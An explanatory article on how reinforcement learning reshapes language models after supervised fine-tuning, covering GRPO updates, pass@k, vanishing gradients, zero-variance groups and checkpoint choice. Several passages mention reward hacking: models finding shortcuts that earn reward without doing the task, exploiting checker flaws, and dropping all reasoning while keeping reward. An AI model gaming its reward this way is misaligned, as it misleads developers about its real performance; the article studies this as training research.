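# How reinforcement learning changes a language model after supervised fine-tuning: plateaus, drift and collapse

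## The two training stages and what is measured during the second

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model contains a lot of information but answers questions unreliably, so developers train it further. This second stage, called post-training, mainly uses two methods, usually in the following order. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example answers until it tends to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, which are scored, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

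The RL stage used to be much smaller than pre-training. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) puts RL for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, at about 5% of the processor hours used for pre-training. For Beam, a model from October 2026, RL took more than 1.7 times as many hours as pre-training. Runs of that size give a model a lot of time to change, including in unintended ways.

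### One sum, learned twice

Take the problem 2 + 2 × 6. For SFT, a person or a stronger model writes out a solution: multiplication comes first, 2 × 6 is 12, and adding 2 gives 14. Training works through that text token by token and nudges the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that fix its probabilities, so that each token of the solution becomes a little more probable given the ones before it. *TMS* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise as

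$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^*|x)\right]$$

where x is the prompt, y* is the reference answer and π with parameters θ is the policy: the model seen as a probability distribution over answers. The reference answers stay fixed while the policy changes. A model that would have reached 14 by a different but sound route earns nothing for it, because only the reference wording counts.

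On-policy RL needs no worked solution, only a way to check the result. The current model answers the question eight times, a program compares each final number with 14, and training raises the probability of the answers that passed. "On-policy" means that the answers come from the current model, so the training data change as the model changes. Researchers call each sampled answer a rollout; for an agent that acts over several turns, the rollout is the whole episode. When a program checks the answers, as it can for sums or for code with tests, the method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier systems such as OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) instead used a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons of answers.

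### One GRPO step

A large share of the published RLVR runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Yamani, in *Advanced Understanding of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in DeepSeekMath*, goes through a step with this same sum. The model samples eight answers; four give 14 and four give something else, such as 16 or 10. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The group's mean is 0.5, so subtracting it leaves +0.5 for the right answers and −0.5 for the wrong ones. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, 0.53, gives +0.94 and −0.94. These are the advantages:

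$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If only two of the eight answers had been right, the same calculation would give each right answer an advantage of +1.62 and each wrong answer −0.54, so a right answer is reinforced more strongly when right answers are rarer in the group. If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group provides no reward signal.

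*Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, reduces the update that follows to the direction in parameter space that makes a token more probable, multiplied by a number for how good the outcome was. The token becomes more likely if that number is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. This is crude, because a muddled step in a solution that happens to end in 14 gets the same push as the good steps around it.

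Clipping and a KL penalty both limit the update. Clipping is based on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. At the common setting of 0.2, the objective gives no further gain for raising a good token's probability above 1.2 times its old value or lowering a bad token's below 0.8 times. KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model, and GRPO subtracts a multiple of it from the objective. *DeepSeekMath* set that multiple, β, to 0.04 and sampled 64 answers per question. RL raised its model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% after SFT to 51.7%.

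Many later runs omit the KL penalty. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open RL system for mathematics, dropped it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. Hugging Face's documentation for *GRPO Trainer*, a widely available training tool, now gives zero as the default for β, the penalty's weight.

The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a learned value estimate as its baseline instead of the group average used in GRPO. This estimate typically comes from a second network about as large as the policy.

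### What the logs record, and what they can hide

Training reward is the average score that the training checker gives the model's rollouts on the training prompts. It can differ a good deal from true performance, meaning how well the model does the task its developers intended. In most of the *DAPO* runs, reward climbed steadily whatever the settings, but the final reward "often exhibits little correlation" with accuracy on the validation set. *DAPO* attributes this to overfitting.

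Held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on problems kept out of training, is the usual estimate of true performance. It depends on how answers are graded. In one long run in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the share of answers with the required formatting tags rose from 0.108 to 0.983, while accuracy under lenient grading rose from 0.300 to 0.408. A grader that required the tags would have mixed a large gain in formatting with a modest gain in reasoning. If the held-out test uses the same checker as the reward, it will also mark as correct any wrong answer that exploits a flaw in the checker.

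Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is right, averaged over problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. With p(x) as the success probability on problem x,

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1-(1-p(x))^k\right]$$

In practice an evaluator draws n answers per problem, counts the c correct ones, and computes the chance that a random k of the n would include a correct one:

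$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 0.26 and its average pass@256 is almost 1. If training lifts the first problem to 90% and drops the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 0.45 while pass@256 falls to 0.5. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported that pass@1 rose and pass@256 fell in real models as RLVR went on. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model beat its RL-trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. Their mathematics runs applied RL directly to base models, without SFT, so the results are indirect evidence about RL after SFT.

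Papers disagree on how large k should be. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls for the whole pass@k curve up to k = 256, since pass@1 alone would miss a loss of coverage. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32, because a large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck. This concern is reasonable, since guessing at random among a thousand integers would score about 23% at k = 256. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that the measure is biased by construction towards such lucky answers, and proposes counting only problems that a model solves in at least a set fraction of its attempts. Yue and colleagues checked the base model's reasoning by hand on 25 very hard grade-school problems that it had solved at least once. They found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of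 them, so guessing explains little of the model's success on those problems.

Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. It is 0.69 (in natural-log units) when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when the split is 99 to 1. Very low entropy means that the rollouts are nearly identical and the model has stopped exploring, while very high entropy often goes with gibberish and repetition. Entropy also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities. *LiteResearcher* (2026), which trained a web-research agent in two stages, logged higher entropy in the second stage because it raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0. Within each stage, entropy fell steadily while accuracy improved, so falling entropy doesn't necessarily mean that training is going wrong.

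KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, but not whether the change is an improvement. Better arithmetic and a new verbal tic can raise it by the same amount. Hugging Face's trainer records KL divergence only when β, the weight on the KL penalty, is above zero. The default is zero, so a run on default settings doesn't record it.

Response length is easy to track but also easy to misread. The *LiteResearcher* agent's episodes became shorter in the first stage, as it stopped looping, and longer in the second, as it searched more. Accuracy rose in both stages. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a much worse case, in which a model had to reason about which of two research ideas would do better. Near step 24,000, its answers became much longer and the reward dropped sharply. The answers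 then shrank to nine tokens and stayed there, and the reward recovered. They kept the format and the verdict but no longer included any reasoning, and the recovered reward did not reflect this loss.

The gradient norm is the size of the gradient that a batch produces, before the optimizer turns it into a parameter change. In *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), the InternLM model repeatedly collapsed under plain GRPO, with large gradient swings late in training. Such swings are a warning sign, but they don't establish cause and effect. A small norm can mean that the model has little left to learn or that the rewards have stopped differing.

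The last quantity is reward variance, the spread of rewards among rollouts for one prompt. In the practitioner's guide *The post-training instrument cluster*, von Csefalvay (2026) calls its square root, the standard deviation within groups, the most important number in a GRPO run, and warns against reading much into the loss, which can rise, fall or oscillate while training goes well. The name of the logged quantity "reward_std" can mislead because its definition has changed. An earlier version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defined it as the average spread within groups, but the current version defines it as the spread over the whole batch. If the model always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest, the batch figure is about 0.5 and looks healthy, even though the spread within every group is zero. The current trainer also logs the fraction of samples in zero-variance groups,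 which would reveal the problem.

### The three-phase picture as a hypothesis

In a stall, the chosen measure stops improving but the model doesn't get worse. A collapse is a large and lasting fall in either performance or the variety of answers. Whether a model appears to have collapsed can depend on what is measured. For example, the reward of the forecasting model above dipped only briefly, but its reasoning collapsed permanently.

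One common picture of RL after SFT has three phases. First, RL reduces the format errors and excess length that SFT left behind and recovers general ability lost during SFT. Progress then levels off, and during this plateau the model finds shortcuts, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the intended task. Finally, the rewards stop varying and the model collapses.

This picture is a hypothesis, and nobody appears to have followed a single run through all of it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, calls the finer dynamics within RL training "largely unexplored", and the accounts of training phases it reports have two stages. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) describes a rapid rise with falling entropy and then a plateau, during which the model still makes small real gains by resolving uncertainty at a few critical points in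 its reasoning. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues from theory and a toy example that training first reinforces answers that were already likely, and that better but initially rare answers can gain ground later. If so, a longer run might help.

Three causal links hold the picture together, and each could fail without the others:

- The early repairs run out, and that is why reward flattens.
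- Shortcuts spread while honest progress is slow, and because a good shortcut works on almost any prompt, rollouts for the same prompt start to score alike.
- Equal rewards remove the learning signal, and performance collapses.

The last of these is incomplete. When a group has no reward variance, the reward doesn't push the model in any direction, which on its own predicts a stall. Something else must make the model worse, perhaps noise from the few groups whose rewards still vary. Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, link a vanishing signal to poor RL results, but in models that entered RL with too few successes to learn from. That differs from a healthy run losing its reward variance halfway through.

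If early RL smooths the SFT model, a measured fault of that model should shrink within the first stretch of RL. In *TMS*, for example, 500 steps of SFT raised accuracy on MATH from 48.1% to 52.5% but cut it on ARC-C, a set of science questions, from 66.9% to 59.1%. Recovery of the ARC-C score during early RL would count as smoothing. A plateau requires a named measure that stays flat for a reason other than the training schedule. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, accuracy appeared to plateau because the learning rate was shrinking, and it rose again once the researchers held the rate constant. Showing that the model uses shortcuts during the plateau requires grading its answers with a check that the reward does not use. In the final phase, the share of zero-variance groups should climb before held-out accuracy or variety falls, the fall should last, and restoring the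 variance in an otherwise identical run should prevent it.

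## How reward moves probability, and when the signal vanishes

The arithmetic of a single update explains why the learning signal vanishes when rewards are equal, and why RL tends to favour answers the model already gives often. Both effects are easiest to see in a toy example with one prompt and a few possible answers.

### The update for a handful of answers

Give each answer i a score θ, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

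$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

A language model does this at every token, with its whole vocabulary in place of the few answers. If answer i earns reward r, the average reward is J = Σ p_j r_j. Raising one score slightly raises that answer's probability at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers each other answer's at the rate p_i p_j. Adding up the effects on J gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i r_i - p_i\sum_j p_j r_j = p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

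Training changes each score by this amount times a step size. The first factor in the amount is how often the model gives the answer, and it causes most of the problems. The second is the answer's advantage. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) analyses this update in detail.

Suppose the model solves 2 + 2 × 6 by route A with probability 0.4 and by route B with probability 0.1, both reaching 14, and otherwise answers 16. The average reward is 0.5. With a step size of 1, A's score rises by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, B's rises by 0.05, and the wrong answer's falls by 0.25. The new probabilities are about 0.497, 0.107 and 0.396. Both correct routes have become more likely, but A is now about 4.6 times as likely as B, up from 4 times.

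A more likely answer can at first gain faster than a better one. In an example from Mei and colleagues, three answers earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and start with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The average reward is 0.149, so the second-best answer's score initially rises more than four times as fast as the best answer's. When the first two starting probabilities are swapped, training converges quickly. With exact gradients, training always converges to the best answer eventually, but *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) cites a proof that this can take exponentially long, intuitively because the best choice can have a probability close to zero. Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, uses the same small model to study when a policy learns to cheat before it learns to do the task.

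### Why the likelier of two right answers pulls ahead

Take two answers that both earn the highest reward, r*, and let the first be likelier. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is just the difference between their scores, and under very small steps it changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = (p_1 - p_2)\,(r^* - J)$$

Both factors are positive as long as the model sometimes gives a worse answer. The gap therefore widens, which keeps the first factor positive, and the second answer never catches up. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) contains what seems to be the first proof of this. It also contains a proof that the probability of every option earning less than the maximum falls towards zero. Geodesic published the shorter proof given here.

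If training in the example above continues in very small steps, the probability of route B rises to a peak of about 0.108 and then declines. By the time the model is right 99% of the time, it uses route A for about 96% of its answers and route B for about 3%, although the two routes always earned the same reward.

Plain gradient ascent widens the probability ratio between equally rewarded answers, though the objective doesn't require it. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) points out that a model that always gives one right answer and a model that spreads its probability over all the right answers both get the maximum score. Natural policy gradient, which measures steps by how much they change the probabilities, drops the extra factor of p_i, according to *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019). Two equally rewarded answers then keep their ratio.

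A KL penalty changes the result too. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the policy that best trades reward against distance from the starting model. If training has found every right answer, each one gains in proportion to its starting probability, so the ratios among them again stay the same. But training finds only the answers it samples, and it is more likely to sample the common ones. The paper also notes the opposite effect for wrong answers, where training pushes the most common errors down hardest and so flattens the distribution over errors.

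GRPO has to estimate its updates from a handful of rollouts, which makes the concentration worse. Lochab and colleagues show that, for two right answers, the expected change in the log-ratio is proportional to the gap between their probabilities, as it is when the probabilities are known exactly. But in any one group, even two equally likely answers will rarely appear equally often, by chance. In a toy environment where all right answers started equally likely, GRPO amplified whichever one came up more, and the policy collapsed onto an arbitrary one of them. Geodesic's simulations also started with equal probabilities that diverged by chance, though less with larger batches and a lower learning rate.

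Rare answers are at the greatest disadvantage because they are seldom sampled. An answer with a probability of 1% has only a 7.7% chance of appearing in a group of eight. When it doesn't appear, it gets no direct reinforcement, and it loses probability as the sampled correct answers gain. In a real language model, answers share parameters, so a rare solution can rise along with a common one that uses similar steps. Lochab and colleagues' conclusion that answers with a probability far below one divided by the group size can't recover is therefore too strong for real models. Geodesic also says its toy models don't prove that language models behave this way.

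### The vanishing-gradient theorem

One result does carry over to full-sized networks. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that a prompt's expected gradient is close to zero whenever the standard deviation of its reward is small. With V as the expected reward on prompt x, and rewards between −1 and 1, their bound is

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\;\text{STD}[r]^{2/3}$$

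Here L is the maximum length of the answer in tokens, and γ measures how strongly the network's token scores respond to changes in its parameters. Cutting the reward's standard deviation a thousandfold cuts the bound a hundredfold. The bound doesn't depend on the average reward, so a model whose answers are all equally mediocre gets almost no gradient towards better ones.

Softmax makes the signal vanish when rewards vary little. In the small model, it makes each answer's score change by p_i (r_i − J), the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the mean. The sizes of these changes add up to Σ p_i |r_i − J|, the average distance between a reward and the mean, which can never exceed the standard deviation. When the standard deviation is small, every answer is either rare or has a reward close to the mean, so its score barely changes.

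In the full proof, Razin and colleagues make the same split by picking a cut-off c and separating the answers whose reward is within c of the mean from the rest. The first group contributes at most 2Lγc to the gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from a mean, the second group has a total probability of at most STD²/c² and contributes at most 4Lγ·STD²/c². Setting c to STD^(2/3) makes both terms proportional to STD^(2/3), and their sum is the bound. Since L can run to thousands of tokens, the bound may be far above the actual gradient. It guarantees that the signal disappears as the spread approaches zero, but doesn't establish how small a spread is too small in practice.

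Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem. In the small model, SFT raises the target answer's score by 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability. If p is 0.001, the increase is 0.999. If the same answer is the only one that earns a reward of 1, RL raises its score by p(1 − p), or about 0.001. For a simple linear classifier, Razin and colleagues proved that the time RL needs to correct a mistake grows at least as fast as 1/STD², while for SFT it grows no faster than the logarithm of 1/STD. At a standard deviation of 0.01, ignoring constants, these bounds are 10,000 for RL and about 5 for SFT.

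PPO's clipping doesn't prevent vanishing gradients, because it can only alter the gradient once the policy has moved away from the one that generated the samples. Razin and colleagues show that the gradient of the clipped objective differs from the plain gradient by at most a multiple of the distance between the two policies. The policies are identical at the start of each PPO iteration, so the bound on the plain gradient applies exactly, and the distance usually stays small for the rest of the iteration. They prove a similar result for the version of PPO that uses a KL penalty instead of clipping.

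Most of these runs use the Adam optimizer, which rescales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. This doesn't restore a prompt's vanishing gradient, because Adam works on the gradient of the whole batch. If one prompt contributes 1,000 times as much as another, it still does after rescaling. A higher learning rate has the same limitation. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, Razin and colleagues got a training reward of 0.101 at the default learning rate, and between 0.012 and 0.053 at rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher. Raising the sampling temperature or adding an entropy bonus didn't help either.

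These language-model experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are very small by current standards, and they can't fully separate a vanishing gradient from a failure to sample good answers. Razin and colleagues separated the two in a second set of experiments by training small classifiers on images and sentence pairs, with so few possible labels that they could compute the exact gradient without sampling. For some examples, they chose a correct label to which the model had learned to assign a very low probability. RL failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while SFT did so quickly. The same thing happened when the starting reward was fairly high, as the theorem predicts.

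### Zero-variance groups under right-or-wrong rewards

With a checker that gives 1 or 0, the spread depends only on the success rate p. In a group of g independent rollouts, let S be the number of successes. The group's mean reward is S/g, and its variance is (S/g)(1 − S/g). The mean of S/g is p, and the mean of its square is p² + p(1 − p)/g. Subtracting the second from the first gives the expected variance within a group:

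$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

A group has zero variance only if every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, so

$$P(\sigma^2 = 0) = p^g + (1-p)^g$$

For groups of eight, the formulas give:

| Success rate p | Expected variance | Chance all wrong | Chance all right | Chance of zero variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.4% | 0.4% | about 1% |
| 0.083 | 0.067 | 50% | almost 0 | 50% |
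| 0.02 | 0.017 | 85% | almost 0 | 85% |
| 0.95 | 0.042 | almost 0 | 66% | 66% |

Aphale and Liu prove both formulas. They call the success rate in the second row p*(g), and most groups have zero variance when the success rate is below this threshold. It is 0.159 for groups of four, 0.083 for eight, 0.042 for 16 and 0.021 for 32, or roughly 0.69 divided by the group size. By symmetry, most groups of eight also have zero variance when the success rate is above 0.917.

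*Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes expected variance from the chance of zero variance. At a success rate of 0.083, going from eight rollouts to 16 raises the expected variance only from 0.067 to 0.071, but it halves the chance of a zero-variance group from 50% to 25%. Larger groups mostly help by making usable comparisons more common, and they can't help with a prompt that the model always or never solves.

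Both formulas apply to one prompt at a time, so using an average success rate can give the wrong share of zero-variance groups. In the earlier case of a model that always solves half of its prompts and never solves the rest, the average gives about 1% instead of 100%. Any spread in difficulty makes the true share higher than the one calculated from the average, because the curve bends upwards. Aphale and Liu's 85% for their worst run is an estimate based on an average success rate of 0.020 on 40 test problems, not on the training prompts. It is probably too low if the training prompts were about as hard. Measured shares also depend on the mix of prompts.

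### What dividing by the standard deviation does

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation partly offsets the loss of signal. Take a group of eight with one success. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the success gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the general formulas, in which q is the share of successes in the group:

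$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by g − 1 instead of g and gives advantages of 2.47 and −0.35. Yamani's worked step above also uses the sample standard deviation. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the success would have an advantage of only 0.875, about a third as much.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show what this does to the whole update. Let s₊ be the average direction in parameter space that makes the successful answers likelier, and s₋ the same for the failures. Adding up all eight advantages gives an update of exactly

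$$\sigma\,(s_+ - s_-)$$

where σ is the group's standard deviation. In Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, the multiplier is σ² instead. Compared with an evenly split group, and for the same difference in direction, a group with one success in eight moves the model 66% as far under GRPO and 44% as far under Dr. GRPO. The division therefore gives extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts. In a simulation of 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable parameter, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO raised the hardest quarter to a 99% success rate, compared with 88% for Dr. GRPO. Their identity covers right-or-wrong rewards and the first step after sampling, and sets aside clipping and the KL penalty.

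Unlike Adam, this division rescales each prompt separately. But it can only enlarge existing reward differences within a group, and Ellison and colleagues note that removing it doesn't create a signal when all the rewards are equal. Bay and Yearick calculate that, at a success rate of 5%, a group of eight rollouts gives on average only 54% of the push that a very large group would. Reaching 95% of the large group's push takes 69 rollouts at that success rate, compared with 11 for a prompt that the model solves half the time.

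Rewards with finer gradations carry a different risk, because the division can turn a tiny difference in score into a large advantage. If seven answers score 0.50 and one scores 0.51, the last one gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as a lone success among seven failures. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which studies recommendation systems, warns that when such small differences are mostly measurement noise, chance determines the direction of a full-sized update. A nearly uniform group can therefore do more harm than a completely uniform one, in which every advantage is zero.

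### All wrong and all right

With groups of eight, prompts with success rates of 5% and 95% have the same 66% chance of producing a zero-variance group, but they call for different responses. If every answer is wrong, the model still needs to learn how to solve the prompt but has no correct answer to learn from, whereas if every answer is right, it has no room to improve by the checker's standard. A count of zero-variance groups doesn't distinguish these cases, so it needs to be read alongside the average reward.

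A prompt's success rate can go from near 0 to near 1 during training. Ellison and colleagues compare a prompt whose success rate rises from 0.05 to 0.20 with one whose rate rises from 0.55 to 0.92. The second prompt's success rate rises more, but its chance of producing a zero-variance group increases from about 1% to 51%. The first prompt's chance falls from 66% to 17%, so it becomes more useful for training.

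When every answer in a group is correct, a developer can create a signal by adding artificial failures. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates that with eight correct answers and one added failure, each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.33, and that the advantage grows as the developer adds more failures. The paper warns that a larger advantage doesn't lead to better performance.

At either end, a zero gradient leaves the probability of every answer to that prompt unchanged, so any imbalance that built up earlier remains. If routes A and B have probabilities of 96% and 3% when the model stops making mistakes, the reward won't change that gap. The parameters can still change because of updates from other prompts, a KL penalty, weight decay (which shrinks parameters towards zero), or momentum left over from earlier steps. Aphale and Liu suggest that momentum and weight decay degraded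 their stalled model, but they didn't test either one separately.

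## How the supervised checkpoint shapes the run

SFT largely determines how often the model solves each training prompt when RL starts, and therefore how many groups of rollouts will provide a training signal. It also shapes how varied the model's answers are, which limits what RL can find and reinforce. Less visibly, it affects plasticity, meaning how readily further training can still improve the model. Two checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can have the same test score and differ in all of these.

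### High SFT scores can mislead

Developers often start RL from the SFT checkpoint with the best benchmark score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. They varied the SFT examples and the number of epochs (passes over the data), ran GRPO on the resulting models, and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

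Repeating the same examples during SFT can make a model's score before RL a misleading guide to its score after RL. Mistral-NeMo-12B kept improving for up to four epochs of SFT, but its score after RL stopped improving at two. Repeated SFT raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score substantially, but the model then scored lower after RL than it did without any SFT. Some repetition does help. In most of the experiments, two epochs on half the examples gave better scores than one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL.

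Short examples have a similar effect. They resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them quickly and its score rises early. After RL, though, it scores well below a model that was fine-tuned on randomly chosen examples and given the same RL training.

Kang and colleagues propose two better predictors, generalisation loss and pass@64. Generalisation loss is the SFT loss on held-out examples from the same dataset. With more epochs it eventually rises, a sign of overfitting, even while benchmark scores are still improving. Pass@64 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 64 attempts. A model with a higher pass@64 gives GRPO more correct answers to reinforce.

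The table shows how well each measure predicted the score after RL. The first number in each cell is the rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the models is exactly right. The second is R², the share of the variation in final scores that the prediction explains among models left out of the fit.

| What varied in SFT | Pass@1 | Generalisation loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and epochs, Llama | 0.75 / 0.57 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.95 / 0.87 |
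| Amount of data and epochs, Mistral | 0.78 / 0.29 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Choice of examples, Llama | 0.69 / 0.58 | – | 0.94 / 0.92 |
| Choice of examples, Mistral | 0.70 / 0.73 | – | 0.98 / 0.98 |

Generalisation loss has no entry in the last two rows because some datasets are harder to predict than others, so their losses aren't comparable.

The evidence for these results is limited, despite the million GPU hours behind them. Each row is based on only 10 to 17 SFT models, and the R² of 0.57 for pass@64 on Mistral has a standard error of 0.32. The fits exclude Qwen3, whose final scores were close together regardless of its SFT. Pass@64 and the final score also come from the same benchmarks, so pass@64 may be a weaker predictor for other tasks. Even so, pass@64 ranked the models better than pass@1 in all four comparisons.

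### What over-training does to the model

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints of EvoLM-4B, after 2 and 32 epochs of SFT on the same mathematics data. The longer training lowered the training loss from 0.111 to 0.002 and the entropy from 0.184 to 0.024. On MATH-500, pass@1 rose from 15.2% to 15.8%, but the share of problems solved within several attempts fell from 30.5% to 27.0%.

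RL then reversed the ranking of the two checkpoints. The average score across mathematics and general tests rose from 9.1 to 17.0 for the moderately trained model and from 10.0 to 14.9 for the over-trained one. Before RL, the better starting point had the higher success rate within several attempts but the lower pass@1. Aphale and Liu report the same kind of reversal across a series of SFT depths. Entropy is harder to interpret, because a third checkpoint with very little SFT had the highest entropy, 0.281, but solved only 23.4% of the problems within several attempts.

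After 32 epochs of SFT, the weights were also much further from the base model than after 2, and a small subset had moved extremely far. RL moves weights much less than SFT does, so it is unlikely to undo such a shift. During RL, the over-trained model had a much larger gradient norm than the moderately trained one, yet its weights moved less and its reward rose less.

Liu and colleagues suggest that over-training leaves the model in a sharp region of parameter space, where optimization is difficult, but they don't test whether this is the cause. The Adam optimizer may offer another explanation. Besides rescaling each parameter's step, Adam averages its recent gradients. A gradient that alternates between +10 and −10 averages to almost nothing and barely moves the parameter, whereas a steady gradient of 0.1 moves it at nearly the full rate. An over-confident model could plausibly produce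 large, inconsistent gradients, because most of its tokens have a probability close to 1 and contribute very little. A few unlikely tokens then dominate each update, and they differ from one step to the next. Measuring how well successive gradients agree would test this explanation.

The paper also describes a repair called Rejuvenation. Its main step, fusion, averages the over-trained weights with those of the base model:

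$$\theta_{\text{fuse}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{OverSFT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{Base}}$$

Setting α to 0.5 halves every change that SFT made. The second step finds the tokens where the over-trained model's entropy differs most from the base model's, estimates which neurons contribute most to the model's confidence there, and resets the top 1% for each token to their base values.

Fusion alone raised the over-trained model's score after RL from 14.9 to 17.0, level with moderate SFT, and the neuron resets brought it to 17.5. The paper's headline gain of 12.1 points during RL overstates the repair's benefit, because the repair first cut the model's score from 10.0 to 5.4. The final scores are a fairer comparison. On mathematics alone, the repaired model finished slightly behind moderate SFT, at 19.7 against 20.0. On τ-bench Retail, a customer-service test for agents, the repair raised an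 over-trained Qwen3-8B's score after RL from 70.3 to 77.0, compared with 78.3 for moderate SFT. Most of the damage therefore seems reversible if the developer still has the base model, but stopping SFT earlier works about as well.

### Changing only the starting point

Several experiments keep the RL stage fixed and change only the SFT before it. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, borrow PPO's clipping to make SFT gentler. Ordinary SFT keeps pushing the probability of each reference token towards 1. Proximal SFT instead maximises

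$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\right)\right], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}$$

where ρ is the reference token's current probability divided by its probability under a recent copy of the model. With ε at 0.28, a token that starts at 0.10 gets no further push once it reaches 0.128, until the copy is next refreshed. The clipping mostly affects words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which mark a change of direction in long reasoning. Over about ten epochs, entropy dropped sharply after each epoch of ordinary SFT but changed smoothly under the proximal version.

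*Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) changes SFT for agents that work in a computer terminal. A recorded episode alternates between the agent's commands and the terminal's output. Standard SFT trains the model to produce the commands and uses the output only as context. Zhang and colleagues also trained the model to predict the output, using the same episodes, then ran the same GRPO procedure from both the standard checkpoint and the new one.

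| Change to SFT and model | Measure | Standard SFT, before → after RL | Changed SFT, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal SFT, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics average | 48.0 → 52.4 | 47.0 → 53.3 |
| Proximal SFT, Llama3.1-8B | Mathematics average | 36.8 → 40.5 | 35.9 → 41.8 |
| Output prediction, Qwen3-4B | Terminal-Bench pass@1 | 4.5 → 5.6 | 4.4 → 7.2 |
| Output prediction, Qwen3-8B | Terminal-Bench pass@1 | 9.2 → 12.3 | 7.9 → 11.0 |
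| Output prediction, Qwen3-8B | Terminal-Bench pass@16 | 24.7 → 23.6 | 22.5 → 27.0 |

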